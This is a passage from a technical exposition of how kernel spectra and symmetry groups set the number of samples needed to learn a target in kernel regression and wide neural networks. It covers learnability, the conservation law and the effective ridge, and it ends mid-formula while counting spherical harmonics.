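# Sample complexity from kernel spectra: how the symmetry of a target function affects the number of samples needed to learn it

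## Kernels, eigenfunctions and symmetry groups

In machine learning, the sample complexity of a task is the number of training examples a method needs to reach a stated accuracy. Two targets defined on the same inputs can differ in sample complexity by many orders of magnitude, and a theory of sample complexity is an attempt to predict which targets will need many examples.

Such a theory exists for a method called kernel regression. Its behaviour follows from the eigenvalues of its kernel, a list of numbers that each belong to a particular function. The number of examples needed to learn one of these functions is roughly inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. Very wide neural networks can behave like kernel regression, so the theory is also relevant to them. Calculating the eigenvalues is usually hard, but symmetry can limit their size without a full calculation. Functions that a symmetry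 mixes with one another must share one eigenvalue. Since the eigenvalues add up to a fixed total, the eigenvalue shared by a large family of such functions must be small.

### Kernel regression

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two inputs are. It is symmetric, k(x, y) = k(y, x), and positive semidefinite, meaning that the matrix of its values on all pairs from any finite list of inputs has no negative eigenvalues. Two examples are the dot product x·y and exp(−|x − y|²), which falls from 1 towards 0 as the inputs move apart.

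Suppose the training data consist of inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels t₁, …, tₙ. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input x with a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the training points:

f̂(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ), with weights α = (K + δI)⁻¹t.

Here K is the n × n matrix of kernel values among the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, t is the list of labels, and δ ≥ 0 is the ridge. With a single training point, the formula reduces to f̂(x) = t₁k(x, x₁)/(k(x₁, x₁) + δ). If the ridge is positive, the prediction at x₁ falls slightly short of t₁. For the exponential kernel, the prediction shrinks as x moves away from x₁. With more points, the matrix inverse also corrects for similarity between training inputs, so two near-duplicates do not count double.

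The formula has two derivations. In the first, f̂ is the function that minimizes the squared error on the training set plus a penalty on complicated functions. The minimizer always has the finite form above, even if the space of candidate functions has infinitely many dimensions. In the second, the target is a random draw from a Gaussian process with mean zero, and the labels carry Gaussian noise of variance σ². A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariances given here by the kernel. The average of all functions, weighted by their probability given the data, is then f̂ with δ = σ². *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) proves the equivalence, which goes back to Kimeldorf and Wahba (1970).

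### Eigenfunctions depend on the data as well as the kernel

Take any function u of the inputs and replace its value at each x by an average of u over the data distribution, weighted by similarity to x. Most functions change shape under this operation. An eigenfunction keeps its shape and only changes in size:

E_y[k(x, y)u(y)] = λu(x),

where E_y denotes the average over inputs y drawn from the data distribution and the number λ is the eigenvalue. If the data consist of N equally likely points, this is the ordinary eigenvector equation for the N × N kernel matrix divided by N.

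Under mild conditions, the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are nonnegative and the eigenfunctions u₁, u₂, … form a basis, so any target is a weighted sum of them. The eigenfunctions are also orthogonal, meaning the product of two different ones averages to zero over the data. If each is scaled to have a mean square of 1, Mercer's theorem gives k(x, y) = Σ λₘuₘ(x)uₘ(y). Setting y = x and averaging over the data gives the kernel trace, Σ λₘ = E[k(x, x)], which is the fixed total mentioned above.

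The eigenvalues also determine how heavily kernel regression penalizes each component of a function. For a function with coefficient cₘ on each uₘ, the penalty is Σ cₘ²/λₘ, so components with smaller eigenvalues are penalized more, and the fitted function cannot include any component whose eigenvalue is zero. In a random draw from the Gaussian process, λₘ is the variance of the coefficient of uₘ, so eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues contribute little to a typical draw.

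Kanagawa and colleagues point out that a kernel's eigenfunctions and eigenvalues depend on the data distribution as well as the kernel. For example, for inputs with two coordinates, x = (a, b) and y = (a′, b′), the dot-product kernel is aa′ + bb′. If the product ab averages to zero over the data, the functions a and b are eigenfunctions, with eigenvalues E[a²] and E[b²]. Stretching the data threefold along the first axis makes the eigenvalue of a nine times larger, though the formula for the kernel stays the same. If that average is not zero, the eigenfunctions are instead certain linear combinations of a and b.

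The eigenvalues and eigenfunctions are awkward to find for real data because the kernel usually has an explicit formula, but the data distribution is known only through a finite sample. Diagonalizing the n × n kernel matrix gives good estimates of the largest eigenvalues, in time that grows as n³. Ringel, Rubin and colleagues remark in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) that this takes no less computation than running the regression itself, and leaves a list of high-dimensional functions to interpret.

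### How a wide network yields a kernel

Neural networks enter through two separate correspondences, one for training with added noise and one for plain gradient descent.

Consider first an untrained network with one hidden layer of N units. Its output is a sum of N terms, each a random weight times the activity of one unit, and initialization draws the weights independently with variance proportional to 1/N. By the central limit theorem, such a sum becomes Gaussian as N grows, and the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. A random wide network is therefore a draw from a Gaussian process, with the kernel

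k(x, y) = E_θ[f_θ(x)f_θ(y)],

the average, over random parameters θ, of the product of the two outputs. Radford Neal made this observation in 1994 for a single hidden layer. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended it to deep networks by letting the layers become wide one after another, and Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved convergence for deep networks under broad conditions.

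The kernel of a deep network is computed recursively, layer by layer. At the first layer it is x·y divided by the input dimension, up to constants for the weight and bias variances. Each later layer computes a new value from the previous layer's values at the pairs (x, y), (x, x) and (y, y), using a rule that depends only on the activation function and those constants. The kernel of a fully connected network therefore depends only on x·y and the lengths of x and y, so rotating both inputs together leaves it unchanged.

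Suppose we train a randomly initialized network on squared error by gradient descent, using weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and adding a little Gaussian noise at every step. We set the decay so that, without data, training would preserve the initial distribution of weights. After enough training, the weights settle into a distribution proportional to exp(−L/T), where L is the loss including the decay term and T is the strength of the noise. Ringel and colleagues show that this distribution is exactly the Bayesian posterior when the prior is the distribution of random networks and the labels are assumed to carry noise of variance T. For an infinitely wide network the prior is a Gaussian process, so the output averaged over many training runs equals the prediction of kernel regression with ridge T. The kernel is called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel.

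Plain gradient descent leads to a different kernel. A small step that corrects the error at a training input y changes each parameter θₚ in proportion to ∂f(y)/∂θₚ, and the output at another input x then moves in proportion to

Θ(x, y) = Σₚ (∂f(x)/∂θₚ)(∂f(y)/∂θₚ).

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced this kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. In an ordinary network, Θ depends on the current parameters and changes during training. They proved that as the hidden layers widen, Θ converges to a limit that does not depend on the random initialization and stays constant throughout training.

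The kernel can stay constant while the network learns because the network has so many weights. In a layer of width N, each weight is about 1/√N in size, and coordinated shifts of about 1/N across all the weights can change the output appreciably. Each weight therefore changes very little relative to its initial size. A first-order Taylor expansion around the initial parameters describes such a network well, as explained in the theory summary of *Neural Tangents* (2019), which presents a software library for infinitely wide networks. The outputs then obey a linear equation, and the error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ (taken over the training set) shrinks as e^(−λτ) with training time τ.

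At the end of training, the network's prediction is that of kernel regression with kernel Θ and no ridge, plus a term from the untrained network's random output that averages out over initializations. Jacot and colleagues assumed a smooth activation function, which excludes the widely used ReLU (zero for negative inputs, the identity for positive ones). *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves that a sufficiently wide ReLU network, trained to completion on squared error with infinitesimal steps, gives the same prediction as regression with its NTK.

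The kernel regime is the setting in which either correspondence holds. It assumes very wide networks, the standard scaling of the weights and, for the NTK, a small learning rate. Most importantly, the architecture and initialization determine the kernel independently of the labels. Networks that learn features fall outside this regime because their internal representation, and hence their effective kernel, adapts to the labels.

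The kernel regime is best treated as a solvable case with known limits, and how closely real networks approach it is partly an empirical question. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, standard collections of handwritten digits and small photographs, Lee and colleagues found that the accuracy of fully connected networks approached that of the corresponding Gaussian process as the networks grew wider, and that the best Gaussian process often outperformed conventionally trained networks. Ringel and colleagues are more reserved about how well the infinite-width limit describes deep learning in general. They consider it rarely reached in practice and note that the best performance often occurs at finite width.

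### Rotations and reflections of a circle

A group is a set of transformations that includes the identity, the inverse of every member, and the result of applying any two members in succession. The rotations that carry a regular polygon onto itself form a group, and so do the permutations of a list.

*Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers* (Lavie, Gur-Ari and Ringel, 2024) uses N equally spaced, equally likely points on a circle to illustrate how a group affects a kernel. If the points are numbered j = 0, 1, …, N − 1, a function u on them is a list of N values. Rotating the circle by one step turns u(j) into u(j + 1). Each rotation therefore acts on functions as an N × N matrix, and doing one rotation after another corresponds to multiplying their matrices. A set of matrices that multiply in this way is a representation of the group.

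Some functions hardly notice the rotation. Consider the Fourier modes

uₘ(j) = e^(2πimj/N), m = 0, 1, …, N − 1,

where i is the square root of −1. One step of rotation multiplies uₘ by the constant e^(2πim/N) and does nothing else. Each mode therefore spans a space that every rotation maps to itself. A space with this property that contains no smaller one (apart from zero) is an irreducible representation, or irrep, and its dimension is the number of independent functions in it. The rotations have N irreps here, each of dimension one.

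Now bring in a kernel that depends only on how many steps separate two points, k(j, l) = κ(l − j). Applying it to a Fourier mode gives

(1/N) Σ_l κ(l − j)uₘ(l) = (1/N) Σ_s κ(s)uₘ(j + s) = uₘ(j) · (1/N) Σ_s κ(s)e^(2πims/N).

Applying the kernel multiplies the mode by a number, so the mode is an eigenfunction for any κ. Symmetry therefore determines all the eigenfunctions, and only the eigenvalues remain to be calculated. For example, if six points in a ring have similarity 1 with themselves, 1/2 with their neighbours and 0 with the other points, the eigenvalue of mode m is (1 + cos(πm/3))/6.

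| Function on the six points | Number of independent functions | Eigenvalue of each |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (m = 0) | 1 | 1/3 |
| One wave around the circle (m = 1 and 5) | 2 | 1/4 |
| Two waves around the circle (m = 2 and 4) | 2 | 1/12 |
| Alternating +1 and −1 (m = 3) | 1 | 0 |

Counting each pair twice, the eigenvalues add up to 1, which is the average of k(x, x), as they must.

The pairs come from reflections. Reversing the direction of numbering, j → −j, turns uₘ into u₋ₘ, and on six points u₋₁ is the same function as u₅, so this reflection swaps u₁ and u₅. Together they span the same space as the cosine and the sine that make one wave around the circle. Rotations mix the cosine with the sine, so no nonzero function in that space is only rescaled by every rotation and reflection. Once the group includes reflections, the space is therefore a single irrep of dimension two, with one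 eigenvalue. The kernel in this example already has reflection symmetry, because k(x, y) = k(y, x) forces κ(s) = κ(−s). *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) uses a circle of ten points as a test case, where the eigenfunctions also come in pairs with equal eigenvalues.

Symmetry determines which eigenvalues must be equal, but not how large they are. The constant function and the alternating function each span a one-dimensional irrep, yet the constant function has the largest eigenvalue in the table and the alternating function has eigenvalue zero, so this kernel cannot learn the alternating function from any number of examples.

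The multiplicity of an irrep is the number of times it occurs. Suppose a second ring of N points surrounds the first, at the same angles, so that each rotation turns both rings together. Every wave pattern now exists once on each ring, and the two copies respond to rotations and reflections in the same way, so their irrep has multiplicity two. Symmetry does not determine how the kernel combines the copies, so for each wave pattern we still have to diagonalize a 2 × 2 matrix, whose two eigenvalues are generally different. An irrep of dimension d that occurs Ω times contributes Ω eigenvalues, each repeated d times.

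### Why a shared symmetry forces equal eigenvalues

The circle is a special case of a short argument. Suppose that for every transformation g in a group the kernel satisfies k(gx, gy) = k(x, y), and that gx is exactly as likely as x under the data distribution. Let u be an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ, and consider the transformed function u(gx). Then

E_y[k(x, y)u(gy)] = E_y[k(gx, gy)u(gy)] = E_z[k(gx, z)u(z)] = λu(gx).

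The first step uses the symmetry of the kernel. The second substitutes z for gy, which is valid because gy has the same distribution as y. The last applies the eigenfunction equation for u at gx. So u(gx), as a function of x, is also an eigenfunction with the same eigenvalue λ.

The functions with a given eigenvalue therefore form a space, called an eigenspace, that the group maps to itself. Each eigenspace is built from whole irreps, since an irrep by definition contains no smaller nonzero space that the group maps to itself. For example, an eigenspace that contains the cosine also contains the sine. Where an irrep occurs only once, all its functions are eigenfunctions with a common eigenvalue, and they can be identified from the group alone. Where it occurs several times, the kernel determines which copies consist of eigenfunctions with a common eigenvalue. In the two-ring example, the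 functions in these copies are usually mixtures of inner and outer waves.

Both conditions are necessary, though the one on the data is easy to forget. If we delete one of the six points and keep the same kernel, the remaining five form a row with two ends, and the eigenvalues become (1 + cos(πm/6))/5 for m = 1, …, 5, or about 0.37, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03. The kernel formula is still symmetric under the rotations, but the data are not, so the pairs of equal eigenvalues split and all five values are different.

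### Kernel symmetry and invariant kernels

The condition k(gx, gy) = k(x, y) concerns both inputs moving together. A stronger condition, k(gx, y) = k(x, y), lets one input move alone. Ringel and colleagues call the weaker property equivariance and the stronger one invariance; the names used here are kernel symmetry and invariant kernel. Let g flip the sign of an input, x → −x, and compare:

- k(x, y) = (1 + x·y)² stays the same if both inputs flip, but becomes (1 − x·y)² if only one does.
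- k(x, y) = 1 + (x·y)² stays the same even if only one input flips.

The first kernel has the symmetry but is not invariant. Regression with it can fit a target such as the first coordinate of x, which changes sign under the flip. With the second kernel, every term in the predictor satisfies k(−x, xⱼ) = k(x, xⱼ), so every fitted function takes equal values at x and −x, whatever the training data. Regression with this kernel therefore cannot learn the first coordinate of x. Averaging the first kernel over the flip gives the second, removing the term 2x·y and with it all the functions that change sign.

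The contrast is greater on the circle, where the six-point kernel in the table has rotation symmetry and five of its six eigenvalues are positive. An invariant kernel, which stays the same when only one of its two points is rotated, must give every pair of points the same score. If that score is 1, the constant function has eigenvalue 1 and the other five eigenvalues are 0.

A fully connected network in the kernel regime has kernel symmetry under rotations of its input space but is not invariant under them, so it can learn a target that depends on one particular direction. If the data has the same rotation symmetry, however, linear functions of every direction have the same eigenvalue, and in d dimensions d of these functions are independent.

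## How an eigenvalue sets the number of samples

The d linear functions share an eigenvalue in a fully connected network, so they all need the same number of samples. To calculate that number from the eigenvalue, we need a formula for how much of an eigenfunction the regression recovers from n samples.

### The learnability formula

Let the target be g = Σ gₘuₘ, and write the ridge as σ², the noise variance to which it corresponds. Kernel regression chooses the coefficients cₘ of the fitted function to minimize

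Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − tᵢ)² + σ² Σₘ cₘ²/λₘ.

If n is large, the first sum is close to n times an average over the data distribution. The eigenfunctions are orthogonal with mean square 1, so this average equals Σₘ (cₘ − gₘ)² plus a constant for the label noise. The problem then splits into one small problem per eigenfunction, minimizing n(c − g)² + σ²c²/λ, with the solution

c = g · λ/(λ + σ²/n).

The factor λ/(λ + σ²/n) is the learnability L of the eigenfunction, the fraction of its coefficient that the regression recovers. In the Gaussian-process view, λ is the variance of the coefficient before any data arrive, and σ²/n is the error variance of an estimate that averages n noisy labels. The regression shrinks this estimate toward zero, and shrinks it more when σ²/n is larger relative to λ.

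Learnability reaches 1/2 at n = σ²/λ. With a tenth of that many samples it is 0.09, and with ten times as many it is 0.91, so most of the change happens within about two factors of ten. Lavie and Ringel (2024), in *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data*, solve the formula for the number of samples at which learnability reaches 1 − ε:

n = σ²(1 − ε)/(λε).

Reaching 0.9 therefore takes nine times as many samples as reaching 0.5, and reaching 0.99 takes 99 times as many. The target accuracy changes the constant but not the dependence on 1/λ.

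### A fixed trace and a large family

Consider one copy of an irrep of dimension D. Symmetry gives its D functions the same eigenvalue λ, so together they contribute Dλ to the trace. The other eigenvalues are not negative, so Dλ cannot exceed the whole trace:

λ ≤ trace/D.

By the learnability formula, a function in this copy reaches learnability 1/2 at n = σ²/λ samples. Since λ is at most trace/D, n is at least σ²D/trace, or σ²D for a kernel with trace 1.

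The bound would be exact only if the copy held the entire trace. If the copy holds a share s of the trace, its eigenvalue is s · trace/D, and the required number of samples is larger than the bound by a factor of 1/s. If the irrep occurs Ω times, its Ω eigenvalues add up to at most trace/D. Their average is therefore at most trace/(ΩD), though the eigenvalue of a single copy may still be close to trace/D.

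Even without symmetry, the trace limits how many functions can be easy to learn. At most trace/λ eigenfunctions can have an eigenvalue of λ or more, so if the trace is 1, at most 100 can have an eigenvalue of 0.01 or more. The trace alone doesn't rule out any particular function being among those 100, but symmetry can. If a function belongs to a family of 10,000 eigenfunctions that share an eigenvalue by symmetry, it can't be among the 100, because the rest of the family would have to be too.

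### Three families and one extra function

Suppose a kernel has trace 1, the ridge is 1, and there are three eigenspaces, each a single copy of an irrep. Their dimensions are 1, 10 and 1,000, and their shares of the trace are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing each share by the dimension gives eigenvalues of 0.5, 0.03 and 0.0002. We then add a single eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.0001, which hardly alters the trace.

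| Functions in the eigenspace | Eigenvalue | Learnability at n = 100 | Learnability at n = 10,000 | Samples for learnability 1/2 | Minimum implied by dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 33 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 (added) | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 10,000 | 1 |

The family of 1,000 accounts for a fifth of the trace, not much less than the family of ten, but learning it takes 150 times as many samples because its share is split among a hundred times as many functions. We could have concluded from its dimension alone that it needs at least 1,000 samples.

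For the added function, the dimension implies a minimum of only one sample, but the function needs 10,000, twice as many as any member of the largest family. The argument does not rule out a small eigenvalue that belongs to a single function.

A large dimension therefore proves that a function is hard for the kernel, but a function with a small dimension can also be hard, because λ ≤ trace/D is only an upper limit on the eigenvalue. Even for a one-dimensional irrep, the eigenvalue can fall below this limit by any amount. The alternating function on six points, which has dimension one and eigenvalue zero, was an extreme case. The best-known case in learning theory is parity, the product of all the coordinates of a string of +1s and −1s. Proving that a function is easy requires a lower limit on its eigenvalue, which has to be calculated for the particular kernel. Dimensions also do not rank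 functions by difficulty, as the last two rows of the table show.

### A limit that does not depend on the ridge

The minimum σ²D/trace vanishes when the ridge is zero, which is the case that corresponds to training a wide network to completion by plain gradient descent. Cohen, Malka and Ringel (2019) point out in *Learning curves for deep neural networks* that the simple formula then implies perfect learning from a single data point. The error comes from replacing the sum over training points with an average over the distribution. With no ridge, infinitely many functions may fit the n labels exactly, and the average does not account for this.

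Simon and colleagues define the learnability of any target g with mean square 1 as the average over inputs of g(x)f̂(x), where f̂ is the function the regression learns from noiseless labels. For an eigenfunction, this is again the recovered fraction of the coefficient. By their conservation law, for any training set, the learnabilities of a complete orthogonal basis of functions add up to exactly n if the ridge is zero, and to less than n if it is positive.

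The proof for the eigenfunctions takes only a few lines. If the target is uₘ, the fitted function is

f̂(x) = Σᵢⱼ k(x, xᵢ)[(K + σ²I)⁻¹]ᵢⱼ uₘ(xⱼ).

Multiply by uₘ(x) and average over x. The eigenfunction equation turns the average of uₘ(x)k(x, xᵢ) into λₘuₘ(xᵢ), which leaves

Lₘ = Σᵢⱼ λₘuₘ(xᵢ)[(K + σ²I)⁻¹]ᵢⱼ uₘ(xⱼ).

Summing this over all m gives the trace of K(K + σ²I)⁻¹, because Σₘ λₘuₘ(xᵢ)uₘ(xⱼ) is the (i, j) entry of the kernel matrix K by Mercer's theorem. If K has eigenvalues μ₁, …, μₙ, the trace is Σᵢ μᵢ/(μᵢ + σ²). Each of the n terms is below 1 when the ridge σ² is positive, and equals 1 when the ridge is zero and K is invertible.

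Symmetry makes the learnabilities within a family equal, just as it did the eigenvalues. If we transform the target and the training inputs by the same g, every kernel value and every label stays the same, and so does the learnability. The transformed training set is as likely as the original. Averaged over training sets, a function and its transformed versions therefore have the same learnability, and because the copy is irreducible, the equality extends to every function of mean square 1 in the copy. Call the common value L. The learnabilities of the remaining eigenfunctions are not negative, so

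DL ≤ n.

The bound contains neither the ridge nor the trace, and its derivation involves no approximation. For any kernel with the symmetry, reaching a learnability L of 0.5 on a function from a family of 1,000 takes at least 500 samples. Simon and colleagues also show that the expected squared error on a target of mean square 1 is at least (1 − L)². With 100 samples, a function from this family has a learnability of at most 0.1, so its expected error is at least 0.81, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

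The law also shows why no kernel works well for every function, because changing the kernel can only move learnability from some functions to others. Simon and colleagues checked the sum on a circle of ten points by training on each of the ten eigenfunctions in turn. The ten learnabilities added up to the number of training points, exactly for regression with the neural tangent kernel and approximately for trained wide networks. *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization* (Simon, 2021) describes the four architectures used: ReLU and tanh networks with one or four hidden layers.

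### The effective ridge

The conservation law limits a whole family of functions but does not determine the learnability of a particular one. To calculate that, we only need to replace the ridge in the simple formula with a larger number.

Suppose the regression has too few samples to learn the family of 1,000 functions in the example. The family still contributes Σ λₘuₘ(x)uₘ(y) to the kernel, summed over those functions. If x and y are the same input, this sum averages 1,000 × 0.0002 = 0.2. If they are different, the terms have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a typical size of √(1,000 × 0.0002²), or about 0.006. The family therefore adds about 0.2 to each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix and almost nothing to the other entries. This has the same effect as a ridge of 0.2, so the functions that the regression cannot yet learn act as noise when it learns the others.

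This reasoning works as long as there are far fewer samples than members of the family. Cohen and colleagues applied it to fully connected networks with zero ridge by expanding the kernel in powers of x·y, keeping the first few powers, and replacing the rest with a noise variance equal to the sum of their coefficients. For a four-layer ReLU network and inputs on a sphere in 50 dimensions, keeping powers up to the third left a noise variance of 0.018. They found that even when they kept only three or four powers, the replacement barely changed the regression's predictions on artificial data and on CIFAR-10 photographs.

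In general a function is partly learned, and only the unlearned part of its eigenvalue should count. The effective ridge R is then the solution of

R = σ² + Σₘ λₘ(1 − Lₘ), where Lₘ = λₘ/(λₘ + R/n).

Both sides of the equation depend on R, so we solve for it numerically, for example by guessing a value and repeatedly substituting the result back in. With no data, nothing is learned and R equals the ridge σ² plus the whole trace. R falls as n grows, and approaches σ² once the regression has learned almost everything. Rearranging the equation gives Σ Lₘ = n(1 − σ²/R), which is the conservation law when the ridge is zero.

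An eigenfunction now reaches learnability 1/2 at n = R/λ. At that point, its family still contributes Dλ/2 to R, so n is at least D/2, which again gives the limit for large families. This bound doesn't depend on the family's share of the trace, because a larger share raises the family's eigenvalue and the effective noise from its unlearned functions by the same factor.

For the three original families, the corrections are moderate when the ridge is 1. At n = 100 the effective ridge is 1.30, and the learnabilities drop from 0.98, 0.75 and 0.02 to 0.97, 0.70 and 0.015. The family of 1,000 reaches a learnability of 1/2 at about 5,500 samples instead of 5,000. With zero ridge, where the simple formula broke down, the effective ridge at n = 100 is 0.203, nearly all of it from the unlearned family. The learnabilities are 0.996, 0.94 and 0.09, and they add up to 100 over all 1,011 functions. The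 family of 1,000 reaches 1/2 at 511 samples, about a tenth as many as with a ridge of 1 but still above the minimum of 500.

Low learnability can also do active harm, because the regression mistakes an unlearnable target for a combination of more learnable functions. Simon and colleagues' formula for the expected squared error, with noiseless labels, is

n/(n − Σ Lₘ²) × Σₘ (1 − Lₘ)²gₘ².

For a target in the family of 1,000, with 100 samples and no ridge, it gives an error of 1.01, slightly worse than always predicting zero. They show that the first few samples increase the error on any eigenfunction whose eigenvalue is below Σ λₘ²/(2(Σ λₘ + σ²)), which is 0.13 in the example at zero ridge. The error there falls from the start only for the eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.5.

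*Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) derives the effective ridge and the error formula with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for averaging over random systems. Simon and colleagues reached the same equations more simply. They treat the values of the eigenfunctions at the training points as independent Gaussian numbers and argue that R/n must be nearly the same for every eigenfunction, because removing one hardly affects the others. They then use the conservation law to find R/n.

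Real eigenfunctions are not Gaussian or independent, so the support for this step is mainly experimental. Canatar and colleagues computed eigenvalues numerically on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and found that the predicted learning curves closely followed the measured ones, even for small training sets. In Simon and colleagues' experiments, the predictions also matched trained networks of width 500 and remained informative at width 50.

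The approximation can fail. Ringel and colleagues warn that when inputs have low dimension and the ridge is small, the regression may mix eigenfunctions instead of recovering a fraction of each. Sollich and Halees (2002) also showed, in *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression*, that kernels with identical eigenvalues can have rather different learning curves. They studied a process whose outputs at different inputs are uncorrelated. In a small version with N equally likely points, the similarity is 1 between a point and itself and 0 between different points, so all N eigenvalues equal 1/N. With zero ridge, the regression matches the target at the sampled points and predicts zero elsewhere, so after N random draws, some of them repeats, the learnability is about 0.63. Linear functions of N independent Gaussian coordinates also have N equal eigenvalues, but N samples determine them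 completely. The inequality DL ≤ n holds in both cases because it doesn't rely on the Gaussian assumption.

### Assumptions

The minimum sample size for a large family rests on five conditions.

- The kernel is fixed before training. The conservation law adds up the learnabilities of different targets under one kernel. If training changes the kernel in response to the labels, each target gets a kernel of its own, and every one of the D functions could have a large eigenvalue under the kernel that its own labels produced.

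- The kernel and the data share the symmetry. Otherwise nothing forces the D learnabilities to be equal. Stretched data can then break the bound. For the dot-product kernel on ten uncorrelated coordinates, scaled to trace 1, trace/D is 0.1, but if 91% of the variance lies along the first axis, that coordinate has eigenvalue 0.91. Lavie and Ringel derive a different bound for data that lack the symmetry.

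- The trace is normalized, as in the version of the bound that Lavie and colleagues state. Multiplying the kernel by 100 multiplies every eigenvalue by 100 and cuts σ²/λ to a hundredth, so σ²D means nothing until we fix the scale. If the trace grows with the size of the problem, σ²D/trace grows more slowly than D. The bound DL ≤ n does not need this condition.

- The target lies inside one irrep. For a mixed target, the learnability is the average of the Lₘ, weighted by how much of the target's mean square lies in each eigenfunction. In the example with ridge 1, a target with 90% of its mean square in the family of ten and 10% in the family of 1,000 has learnability 0.68 at n = 100. Most of it is easy, and the bound applies only to the remaining tenth.

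- The learnability is an average over training sets. A particular training set can favour a particular function. With one training point x₁, zero ridge and k(x, x) = 1 everywhere, the average learnability in the family of 1,000 is 0.0002. But the family contains a function concentrated around x₁, and if all inputs are equivalent under the symmetry, that function has learnability 0.2. The bound therefore holds for a target chosen without regard to the sample, and someone who picks the training inputs to suit the target may beat it.

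Targets in practice are usually mixed, and differences in the mix can make one task harder than another under the same kernel. Canatar and colleagues compared telling 0s from 1s with telling 8s from 9s in MNIST, using the tangent kernel of a two-layer network. The eigenvalues were very similar for the two tasks, but the error fell faster with more samples for 0s and 1s because more of that target lay in the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues.

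A mixed target can also produce a learning curve with steps. The regression learns one family, then needs many more samples before it starts to learn the next, and the error barely changes in between.

### Origins of the argument

*Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models* (Sollich, 2001) described such plateaus in regression with a kernel that differs from the one that generated the data. When the inputs have many dimensions, the plateaus do not depend on the assumed kernel, and the error can pass through maxima between them. A review, *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), notes that for data spread uniformly over the corners of a hypercube, these maxima can appear even if the assumed noise level is correct, and that they disappear if the kernel's length scale and the noise level are tuned during learning. Simon and colleagues credit the 2001 paper with the first formula for expected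 error in terms of kernel eigenvalues and target coefficients. They add that statisticians working on linear regression later derived equivalent results with random matrix theory, and that the two groups were largely unaware of each other.

Cohen and colleagues derive a minimum number of samples from a shared eigenvalue. For any kernel that depends only on x·y, with inputs uniform on a sphere, they divide k(x, x) by the number of independent polynomials of a given degree and call the result a universal bound on the eigenvalue. They credit Sollich with noticing how fast these eigenvalues fall as the number of dimensions grows.

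Around the same time, several groups computed the spectra of fully connected networks directly. Lavie and Ringel list Basri and colleagues (2019), Yang and Salman, Scetbon and Harchaoui, and Bietti and Bach. These groups' results for rotationally symmetric data show that the number of samples grows as the input dimension raised to the degree of the target polynomial. Lavie and colleagues stated the trace-over-dimension bound for a general symmetry group in 2024, to apply it to permutations of tokens. The conservation law came from the study of learning curves, and Simon and colleagues describe it as closely related to a "dimension bound" for linear learning rules that Hsu published in 2021.

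## Fully connected networks learning polynomials on a sphere

Cohen and colleagues derived their bound for fully connected networks whose inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere. The symmetry group consists of all rotations and reflections. Each family contains polynomials of a single degree, and an exact formula gives its size. Theorems also cover this case in unusual detail.

### Why rotating both inputs changes nothing

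This symmetry was already visible in the layer-by-layer formula for the kernel, and it comes from how the weights are initialized. A unit in the first hidden layer computes w·x, so rotating x has the same effect as rotating w the other way. The entries of w are independent Gaussians with equal variance, so rotating w does not change its distribution, and the average over all weights stays the same.

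Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) point out in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* that the tangent kernel of a multilayer fully connected network also has this symmetry whenever the initial weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and a variance that depends only on the layer.

Other initializations can break the symmetry, and in one of their experiments this greatly reduced the error. The target was a sum of cubic terms x³ − 3x, one for each coordinate, in 30 and 50 dimensions. A linearized network with rotationally symmetric random weights did no better than a constant prediction. When they instead fixed the first-layer weights so that each hidden unit depended on a single coordinate, and fitted only the output layer, the error fell well below that of the constant prediction. This is still regression with a fixed kernel, but the kernel favours the coordinate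 axes, and they chose it with knowledge of the target.

### Spherical harmonics and how many there are

On a sphere all inputs have the same length, so a rotationally symmetric kernel is a function h(t) of the cosine t of the angle between the two inputs. Its eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics. A spherical harmonic of degree k is the restriction to the sphere of a polynomial whose terms all have degree k and whose second derivatives along the coordinate axes add up to zero. For example, x₁x₂ and x₁² − x₂² are harmonics of degree two. On the unit sphere in d dimensions, x₁² is the sum of the constant 1/d and a harmonic of degree two, so it is not itself a harmonic. Every polynomial on the sphere is a sum of harmonics, and harmonics of different degrees are orthogonal.

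Rotating a harmonic gives another harmonic of the same degree, so the harmonics of degree k form a space that is invariant under rotations. This space contains no smaller nonzero invariant space. For any point v on the sphere, only one harmonic of degree k, up to a constant factor, is unchanged by every rotation that fixes v. If the space split into two nonzero orthogonal invariant parts, each part would contain a function that is not zero at v. Averaging each function over the rotations that fix v would then give two different harmonics unchanged by those rotations, which contradicts uniqueness. The harmonics of degree k therefore form an irrep, and in three or more dimensions each of these irreps occurs only once. The symmetry alone determines all the eigenfunctions, and the kernel determines one eigenvalue λₖ for each degree.

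In d dimensions, the number of independent harmonics of degree k ≥ 1 is

N(k, d) = ((2k + d − 2)/k) · C(k + d − 3, k − 1),

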